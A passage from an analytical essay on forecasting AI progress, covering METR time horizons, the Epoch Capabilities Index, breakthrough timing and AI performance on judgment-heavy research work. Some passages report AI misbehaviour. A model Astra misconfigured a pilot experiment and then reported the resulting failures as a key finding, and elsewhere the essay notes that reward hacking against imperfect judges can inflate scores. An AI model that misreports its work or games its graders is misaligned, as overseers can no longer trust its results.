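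Ruthenis also argued that if LLMs had even a rudimentary capacity for real autonomy, the crude agents of 2023 would have revealed it. This doesn't follow, because later training can add an ability that earlier models lacked.

Marcus sees Astra's success as a vindication. For almost a decade he has campaigned for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, with explicit objects and rules. Astra wrote down the games' objects and rules in a compact shorthand it invented. ARC Prize likewise describes leading systems as increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic. If Marcus is right, one ingredient he thought LLMs lacked has arrived in a new model from an LLM company, without any pause in METR's trend. He adds that outsiders know little about how Astra works. In late 2024 he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten difficult tasks, and as far as Marcus knew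 in September 2026, no AI had done any of them.

### If AGI needs another breakthrough

In his essay, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI. He argues that how far away AGI is would then depend on how big the missing breakthrough is and how often such breakthroughs happen, so he objects when many people conclude that it must be far away.

The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, dates from 2017. Nine years have passed since then, so Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine more years for an advance of the same size. The chance that one arrives within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. If AGI needs an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it takes about five years or less.

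Some sceptics' forecasts are close to Alexander's. Ruthenis thought that few insights were missing and guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away. The middle of that range is 2035, which is also Alexander's median date for the next transformer-sized advance. Bouchard, much further from Alexander, puts the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 well below one in 1,000. Lindy's law gives a 6/15, or 40%, chance of a transformer-sized advance by then. Someone who accepts the 40% can keep Bouchard's estimate only by believing that such an advance would have less than a one-in-400 chance of leading to AGI in time.

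Bouchard has a good reply to part of this. If AGI depends on a discovery that nobody can foresee, the past ten years of progress are no reason to expect it sooner, and people were wrong to move their forecasts earlier because of that progress. Alexander's calculation does leave out the capability curves. But progress can still matter indirectly, by attracting researchers and money or by producing AI that helps with the search.

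Lindy's law suits this problem if breakthroughs arrive at random, at a steady but unknown rate. As a rough check, four landmarks on Alexander's own list might count as large enough: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. That is about one every 18 years, or a 15% chance of another within three years. Counting only the two since 2010 gives one every eight years and a 31% chance, although starting the count at a breakthrough overstates the rate. So 25% is a reasonable figure for the chance of some breakthrough of this size within three years.

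A 25% chance within three years is too high for the breakthrough that AGI needs. Under the same assumption of random arrivals, the chance falls to 14% if half of such advances would provide the missing ability, and to 6% if AGI needs two of them. ARC Prize thinks reasoning models were as important as LLMs. If so, the last big advance came in 2024, and Lindy's law gives a 25% chance of another within eight months. But most people who think LLMs lack something essential don't think that reasoning models supplied it.

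Alexander expects the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI itself, to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. He also says the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. These two expectations are in tension, because if most of the new researchers work on LLMs, the search for an alternative speeds up much less than you would expect from the size of the field.

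The other assumption is that companies could adopt a breakthrough quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that delay to building up computing power, which companies now have. Reasoning models fit this account, since the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results within about four months and probably spent only about a million dollars on compute for the reinforcement learning. However, reasoning was added to existing LLMs. A replacement for LLMs would have to be trained from scratch, perhaps on chips and software that engineers have spent years tuning for transformers.

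Alexander thinks the most likely outcome is that LLMs stall, companies spend a few confused months trying out ideas they already have, and progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped. Something like this happened in 2024, when reasoning took over as gains from pre-training seemed to be slowing. Such a quick recovery is less likely if a new method has to replace LLMs, because new methods usually start out worse than mature ones. METR's curve could stay flat for years while the new method caught up.

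## The view that the curves do not measure general ability

Most of the argument so far has been about where METR's curve is heading. Some critics think this question is premature, because they doubt that the vertical axis measures what people take it to measure. Some object to how METR timed people. Others think no measure of AI ability, however carefully built, could support talk of exponential progress.

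### How METR timed people

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's human baselines are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. Most of the longer tasks come from a collection called HCAST, which supplies 97 of the original 170 tasks. METR used 286 successful attempts at the HCAST tasks, about three per task. It found most of the participants through its employees' professional networks, and they typically did several tasks each.

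METR paid the people it timed $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task earned a bonus of half their hourly rate for the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person earned a bonus at the full rate. Witkin thinks this rewarded slowness, because most people couldn't count on being the fastest but were always paid for an extra hour. That would be true of someone with nothing else to do, but a freelancer with other paid work waiting gains much less by working slowly, so it's hard to say how much the pay inflated the times.

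There is better evidence that the times are long. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known. Witkin also cites METR's finding that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code.

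The contractors are competent and, like an AI starting a task, new to the code, so their times are a reasonable measure of how hard the task is. But a company that wants to know whether AI could replace an engineer who already knows the code should use that engineer's time instead.

Witkin also worries that models have seen the answers. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of similar tasks that METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. If models memorised some answers, their measured horizons are too long. The trend would also be too steep if newer models memorised more than older ones, but nobody has measured whether they did.

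### Whether the errors change the slope

The usual reply is that if every human time is too long by the same factor, the slope is still right. Witkin answers that the factor probably isn't constant. A very short task takes almost anyone about the same time, but a specialist might finish a long one much faster than the people METR timed. Correcting the times would then reduce those for long tasks by a larger factor than those for short ones, making the trend line shallower.

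Suppose the true time $T$ grows as the measured time $M$ to the power 0.8:

$$T = kM^{0.8}$$

When the measured horizon doubles, the true horizon grows by a factor of only $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74. For the true horizon to double, the measured one must double $1/0.8$, or 1.25, times. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months therefore corresponds to a true doubling time of 4.5 months.

The 0.8 is an assumption, but it is roughly what follows if METR's times are right for one-minute tasks, five times too long for 40-hour tasks, and increasingly too long in between. If the 40-hour times are 18 times too long, the power is about 0.63. The table applies these corrections to the forecast of a working-year horizon, starting from a measured 40 hours in November 2026:

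| Error in METR's 40-hour times | True current horizon | True doubling time | Wait for a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 20 months |
| 5 times too long | 8 hours | 4.5 months | 36 months |
| 18 times too long | 2.2 hours | 5.7 months | 56 months |

In the worst case, the working-year horizon arrives in mid-2031 instead of the summer of 2028. That is a serious delay, though growth is still exponential in every row. The calculation is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code applies to long tasks in general and disappears on short ones.

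Other errors work in the opposite direction and make growth look slower than it is. Time spent reading instructions inflates short tasks by the largest proportion. If five minutes of every task goes on instructions, a horizon that appeared to grow sixfold, from ten minutes to an hour, actually grew elevenfold, from five minutes to 55. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, as ErnestScribbler suspects, the true line is also steeper than the measured one. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

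The slope also depends on the choice of measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the length of the longest task at which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. METR gives human success rates little weight because people had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If many gave up, models would overtake them too easily on those tasks, so the 1.9-month doubling time may be much too short.

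### Recalculating the trend

METR's published error bars leave out uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. To compute them, METR treats each human time as exact and recalculates the horizons many times with some tasks dropped and others repeated. Witkin expects the missing uncertainty would be enormous, if anyone could calculate it at all.

ErnestScribbler calculated much of it in the November 2026 reanalysis that moved the doubling time by less than 10%. The reanalysis allowed for tasks with few attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody finished, for which METR had used an estimate. The error bars on the horizons grew by only 14%.

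The increase is small because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the times for 30 tasks are each typically wrong by a factor of 2.3, some too long and some too short, their average is typically wrong by only about 16%. Having three people per task therefore matters less than it seems. Errors that all the timed people share don't cancel, so a shared error of a factor of 2.3 would shift every horizon by that much. Witkin is right that no error bar can account for a biased sample, but overestimates how much random differences between people would obscure the trend.

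The choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty. METR (2026) warned in a March research note that about 230 tasks span lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. A model's measured horizon therefore depends on which kinds of task are common at each length, and the resulting error is often a factor of two in either direction. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that decided most of the 2025 results. Each is 7% of the tasks in that range, so a developer could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon by training it on a few similar problems.

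By early 2026, METR was also running out of very long tasks that models couldn't solve. It had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Results like these show that the model can do some very long tasks, but not whether its horizon is ten hours or 50.

The curve that METR fits to each model's results can also shorten a model's time horizon when the model does better. Lewis describes changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it had failed, which lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. The logistic curve has a single steepness for tasks of all lengths, so perfect results on short tasks make the whole curve steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR acknowledges a similar problem with its 80% horizons, and says that a more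 flexible curve would be better but that it wanted a method people could easily understand.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted such a curve in October 2026, using METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks from 79 families. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this rise from the data, using the same shape for every model. To check whether the extra flexibility helped, they repeatedly fitted their curves to about four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Their predictions were better than those of a standard logistic method on all 12 of their measures.

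This is where the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes comes from. The correction mostly changes the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new and old curves nearly coincide, so the trend's current level changes little.

They also found that running a model eight times on one task gives METR much less information than running it on eight different tasks. If the attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In fact, they did so 83% of the time.

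It is still unclear which curve to extend. Jonas Moss (2026) found in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that four reasonable trends fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accept much of METR's work but reject its use of human completion time to measure difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they praise the care that went into the tasks. One task was to write software that matches payments across currencies and time zones. It had a 3,000-word specification and took people almost 24 hours. But Marcus and Davis argue that completion time depends on too many things to be a measure of difficulty. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer or the script is unfamiliar. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon,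 while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years, so it isn't clear where songwriting would go on the chart.

They conclude that GPT-4's four-minute horizon is arbitrary. Someone could probably collect one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that average 30 seconds and another that average 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each set right. The chart also can't be used to predict when AI will solve any particular problem, so they think it's misguided to use it to predict what future AI can do.

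Critics are right that GPT-4's four-minute time horizon describes its performance on METR's tasks, not its general ability. The chart can still help predict progress if longer tasks are harder for AI on average, just as a life insurer can predict how many 70-year-olds will die next year without knowing which ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that among METR's software tasks, longer ones are clearly harder, except in the stretch where difficulty is flat.

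The evidence for Marcus and Davis is better outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. When human time and AI success are only weakly related, a model's 50% horizon can still be calculated, but it doesn't mean much. This is a bigger problem for claims about AGI than a few badly timed tasks are, because AGI has to be good at much more than software. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly.

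Becker's main evidence that the trend extends beyond software was that horizons grew at similar rates in other domains. In a comment on the AI news site Transformer, Witkin replied that many of those horizons came from guesses about how long the tasks take humans, that the tests also use unrealistic tasks, and that leading companies train their models hard for all of them. The similar growth rates are still some evidence that the trend isn't peculiar to METR, but that evidence is weaker than the number of tests suggests.

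The time a task takes people may also stop measuring its difficulty as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long. A one-hour bug is hard to split among several people, but a month-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, and a team would divide a year-long project into parts. If AI agents could divide the work as well as a human team, reliable performance on 80-hour tasks might let them make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from an understanding of the whole project that they never write down.

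So a working-year horizon could be much easier or much harder to reach than the multiplication implies. A colleague of Cotra's has instead proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need. A forecast in team time would need a new chart, since the hours one person needs don't determine how fast a team could finish.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need human times. It estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, from the scores alone:

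$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha_b = 1$, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart.

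Epoch AI has scores for about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, though most models have been tested on fewer than half of them. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed the scale.

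METR's formula has almost the same form, with the logarithm of the model's horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's human time in place of difficulty. The ECI is therefore comparable to the *logarithm* of a time horizon. Suppose four models released at equal intervals have horizons of one, two, four and eight hours. The base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the same results that form an exponential curve when plotted in hours form a straight line when plotted as logarithms.

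Lewis found that the raw percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes closely tracks its time horizon, with every six percentage points corresponding to about one doubling of the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its results across all the tasks. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons even more closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). They suggest that METR may be measuring general ability on its task set better than it measures time horizons.

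In May 2026, when METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm, Marcus noted that the model wasn't far off trend on the ECI. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought Mythos had broken with all previous progress. But it isn't evidence that steady progress on the ECI is slower than exponential progress in time horizons, since the same models improving at the same rate can produce both trends.

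### Why the steps may not be equal

Lewis's objection that AI capability has no scale with equal steps applies to both measures. Without equal steps, nobody can say how much better one model is than another, or whether progress is steady, exponential or slowing down.

Minutes don't seem to work as a unit of capability. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If every minute were an equal step in capability, the 426-minute gain between them would be bigger than all earlier progress in AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which almost nobody believes. Converting minutes to hours doesn't help, because it leaves the relative size of the two gains unchanged.

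Taking logarithms makes the gains look more sensible, and Lewis offers a reason it might be right. As a problem gets harder for someone, the time they need seems to grow exponentially. A child might take a minute to work out a multiplication that an adult remembers at once. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student finishes in an hour. Psychologists who study response times often use models of this kind. If Lewis is right, an AI model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon, mostly because of how the time people need increases with difficulty.

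This is plausible, but it doesn't make the logarithm the true scale. Employers pay for time, so anyone interested in AI's economic value has good reason to care about hours. Lewis agrees that different scales suit different purposes. A claim that the length of software tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially can be true, but it doesn't show that intelligence is growing exponentially.

The ECI's equal steps come from an assumption too. Its logistic formula counts the move from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit and the move from 50% to 88% as two, but a different S-shaped function would space the models differently. Epoch AI's data don't show which function is right, since a function made of straight segments explained the scores about as well as the logistic one, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864. Lewis thinks the choice of function makes little difference to the overall picture,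 and worries more about the benchmarks, which people design to distinguish between the models available at the time.

That worry applies to the apparent speed-up of 2024. METR's original set combined 66 very short, single-step tasks with much longer ones. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its score on single-step tasks rises by only two percentage points, but its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 36% to 54%. The same improvement therefore looks much bigger once models have mastered the short tasks and further gains come from the long ones. Lewis finds that scores began to rise faster at about this point.

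Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The two measures might have sped up together because their tests changed in the same way. If so, they aren't independent evidence of faster progress. Lewis says this is far from conclusive, since the ECI is designed to correct for differences in sharpness and may have done so properly.

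A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives a reason to doubt that changes in the tests fully explain the speed-up. On the ECI, the blogger nostalgebraist finds the 2024 speed-up in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which sped up in late 2025. If the scale had simply stretched at a certain level, each company's progress should have sped up when its models reached that level. Tests that favour reasoning could still explain part of the pattern if OpenAI's models got good at reasoning first.

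nostalgebraist goes on to suggest that Anthropic's recent speed-up is the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, METR's estimate that AI caused most of it is too high.

### What rankings can show

Even if all of these measures get only the order of the models right, the best models of 2026 would still be better than those of 2024 at the tasks tested. Some claims about speed would also hold. If one company took a year to get from one level to another and a second company took six months, the second was faster over that stretch on any scale that keeps the models in order. Similarly, someone could say that one group of models is six months behind another without knowing how large the gap in capability is.

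Predicting when AI will cross a threshold doesn't require a scale with equal steps either. If a forecaster predicts that AI will complete half of METR-style month-long tasks by July 2027, relabelling the axis doesn't change the date or make the prediction harder to check. The same is true of predicting when AI will be better than human experts at nearly all cognitive work, because that threshold is a comparison between AI and people.

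A forecaster needs a scale with equal steps, or at least an explicit choice of scale, to claim that progress is exponential, that it has been accelerating over its whole history, or that the latest jump was the biggest yet. The same is true of extending the straight line. A forecaster can still choose the logarithm of the horizon on the grounds that trends on that scale have been regular and have predicted later results well, but has to support that choice with evidence from the chart's record.

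Lewis thinks economic measures, such as the unemployment rate, are the least bad summary of AI progress because people already know why they matter, without needing a theory of intelligence. But these measures have their own delays and distortions. For example, a model can be capable of work for some time before companies reorganise to use it.

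## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to ordinary work

Nearly all of METR's tasks are checkable, meaning a computer can quickly test whether an attempt succeeded. But no program can grade a lot of paid work, such as a manager's decision to drop a product or a scientist's choice of what to study for the next three years. Forecasters who agree about the shape of METR's curve can still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about whether AI is improving as fast at work that depends on judgment.

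### Why training and testing favour the same tasks

In reinforcement learning, something has to score each of a model's attempts. With code, a program can run the tests in seconds, so one machine can score thousands of attempts a day. If the task is to choose a research direction, the result may take a year, and a failure could be due to a poor choice, poor execution or bad luck. Developers can have people or another model grade such work, but people are slow, and a model trained against an imperfect judge may learn to get higher scores without doing better work.

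Benchmarks, like training, depend on tasks that can be scored automatically. Testing one model on METR's original tasks took more than 1,300 runs, which is only practical with an automatic scorer. The tests therefore resemble the training, as Becker noted, and scores could keep rising while performance on other work lagged well behind.

It's also possible that the training helps much more widely. Keeping to a plan, noticing a mistake and trying another approach are useful in almost any job, and a model could learn them from programming problems. Since its first paper, METR has been collecting evidence on how much of this carries over.

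### METR's evidence

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 factors that make real work messy, such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes, and coordinating with others while the situation changes. A task scored one point for each factor that applied. METR's longer tasks averaged less than four points, and none scored above eight. Writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

Among tasks of similar length, each extra point of messiness lowered models' success rate by about eight percentage points. If that relationship held beyond METR's tasks, going from four points to 12 would lower the success rate by more than 60 percentage points. But models improved at about the same rate on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau on either. This supports the assumption of equal slopes, though only over a narrow range, because even the messier half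 was tidy compared with most office work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in other fields. On science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

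METR concluded that its software results were probably not an outlier among the fields it compared, but most of those fields are checkable too. The science and mathematics questions have answer keys, and a program can check whether an agent changed the right setting on a computer. The comparison is therefore good evidence that progress in one checkable field resembles progress in another, but it provides little evidence about tasks that require judgment.

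In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested some judgment tasks directly. Newsroom America describes two that are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already tested this sort of reasoning when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, using a dataset of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks.

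METR did find some progress, rating recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An evaluation can presumably clear that bar without being one METR's staff would want to use. A count of useful evaluations would therefore have shown no change over that year, despite this progress. But two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

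### What happens when staff give AI their own work

AI companies also have evidence from records of what their own staff ask agents to do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) analysed these records for the company's research organisation. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and grouped tasks by how long they would have taken a person.

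Success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days.

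OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

Those last two figures don't fit neatly with the idea that AI is good at checkable work and bad at everything else. A computer can usually test inference code, while monitoring a training run takes some judgment. Checkability is clearly not the only thing that determines how well agents do, and the coding tasks may have been longer or harder.

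Research at OpenAI is also more technical than most office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

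The models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models. An employee who did that would cause more trouble than one who failed to finish, because someone else would have to find the mistake.

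Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But a strict standard can hide improvement below it. Epoch AI had already removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

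### Naam's comparison

Naam challenged METR's chart using figures from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam used the ECI to estimate the 80% horizon each company's model would have on METR's tasks, then compared it with the company's internal 80% horizon. The two differed by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Horizons based on the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

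Naam also estimated that the best models on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes.

A rougher comparison at 50% success gives a smaller gap. If agents at OpenAI complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably a little under three hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, roughly 15 times as long.

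Part of this gap may come from how people estimate task length. METR times people who are new to the code, and these newcomers took up to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, the same task would count as much shorter at OpenAI than at METR. A fifteenfold gap could then appear even if the AI performed equally well in both places.

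Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for this purpose, since an overall score can be a poor guide to software ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the ECI rose by 16 points while METR's horizon doubled about three and a half times, or once every 4.6 points. Using Astra's software score would shorten its estimated horizon by about a quarter and reduce a 33-fold gap to about 24-fold. The conversion could be wrong in other ways, but this correction is too small to remove the gap.

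Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures. A lead for Anthropic wouldn't explain the gaps at the other two companies, since Naam matched each company's model to that company's internal results, but it could mean the gap is smaller at Anthropic. Among released models, Fable 5.1 is three points ahead of Astra on software, which is less than one doubling, but Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead.

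There is some reason to think that gains on checkable tasks carry over to ordinary work. Cotra estimated that AI makes research labour at Anthropic about ten times as fast. If AI did its share of the work instantly and researchers did the rest at their usual speed, AI would have to do 90% of the work to produce that speed-up. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of three-hour tasks. Either Anthropic's agents are much more useful than OpenAI's, or failures take up very little of researchers' time, or the tenfold estimate is too high. The material Anthropic removed from METR's report probably includes evidence that could help decide between these explanations.

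The remaining objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed, or describe the problem too vaguely for anyone to solve it. METR repairs or removes confusing tasks, but a company's records contain whatever its staff asked for.

A small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The example model from METR's formula has a 50% horizon of 300 minutes and an 80% horizon of 76. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, it has to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then falls to 19 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 210. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the 33-fold gap at 80% success but only a little of the 15-fold gap at 50%.

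None of this explains why the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Agents may be improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. Or researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, as OpenAI's September report found they had been doing since January. In that case, success rates for tasks of a given length would rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

### The reliability gap

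Employers often need more than 50% reliability. If an agent gets half its tasks wrong and nobody knows which half, someone has to check all of them. Checking code may take minutes, but checking a legal argument or a market analysis can take almost as long as writing it.

The logistic curve that METR fits to each model's results gives a horizon for any success rate $p$:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\ln 2/b}$$

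Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In the example, $b = 0.7$ makes the exponent almost exactly one, so the horizon at a given success rate is roughly $h$ divided by the odds of success, which are 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%. The last column of the table shows how long each horizon would take to reach 300 minutes if horizons doubled every 3.6 months and $b$ stayed the same.

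| Success rate | Horizon | Months until it reaches 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 minutes | 0 |
| 80% | 76 minutes | 7 |
| 90% | 34 minutes | 11 |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 24 |
| 99.9% | 19 seconds | 36 |

On these assumptions, going from 50% to 99% reliability on a five-hour task takes two years. A forecaster may tolerate that delay, but the three-minute figure is weak evidence about what the model can do at 99% reliability.

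The curve assumes that success becomes almost certain as tasks get very short, but real models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. In March, METR reported that a change to Claude Opus 4.6's short-task results lowered its 50% horizon by a quarter but almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. Using another reasonable curve can also double a recent model's 80% horizon, and the choice of curve is likely to matter even more at 99%.

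METR also tried a curve that caps success at 99.5%, partly because research suggests that people fail trivial tasks about once per 100 to 200 attempts. A model that never exceeded 98.9% success would have no 99% horizon, however good it was at long tasks, and people might not have one either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore compares models with human reliability, and suggests that models will match it at human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. Human reliability is a better standard for AGI than 99%, but the estimate depends on METR's human success rates, which are probably too low.

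Task lengths are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length, so a task that took someone three minutes might have a true length of one minute or nine. A model would need to pass about 300 independent tasks in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time, but METR's original set had only 66 very short tasks.

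### Judgment about experiments

The best evidence that AI is catching up on judgment comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. For each of eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts, the model described an experiment and a separate coding agent ran it. The model then read the results and chose the next experiment, with up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. The coding agent was always the same, so a model couldn't do well just by being a better programmer.

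Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, to attempt the same problems under the same conditions. They compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

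The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, measured by how far they improved on a weak starting solution, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two rates can differ because each further improvement late in a project takes much more computing, so a slightly better model can match an expert's final score in far less time. The three-month doubling time is the right one for estimating savings in computing, but it overstates how fast the results are improving.

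TasteVal shows that AI can do well at work that looks like judgment, but its problems have clear scores. A program can usually grade a solution in under ten minutes, and the model sees its score on a practice set while it works. To find out how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn made messier versions of four problems, in which they hid the scoring method and the practice scores. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

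Both models lost roughly half their efficiency, so the newer one kept most of its lead. We would expect this pattern if performance on messy work were lower but improving at about the same rate as performance on checkable tasks. The evidence is weak, because it comes from two models and four problems, and neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could also see the scores as they worked, and would probably have done worse without them.

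Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas, meaning components that didn't already exist in the research literature. They found none in 540 solutions by models and none in the experts' solutions. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

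TasteVal also gives everyone the problem to work on, so it doesn't test the choice of problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) came closer to testing this in *TASTE*, where they asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They used 92 pairs of proposals on which experienced researchers had largely agreed, and estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

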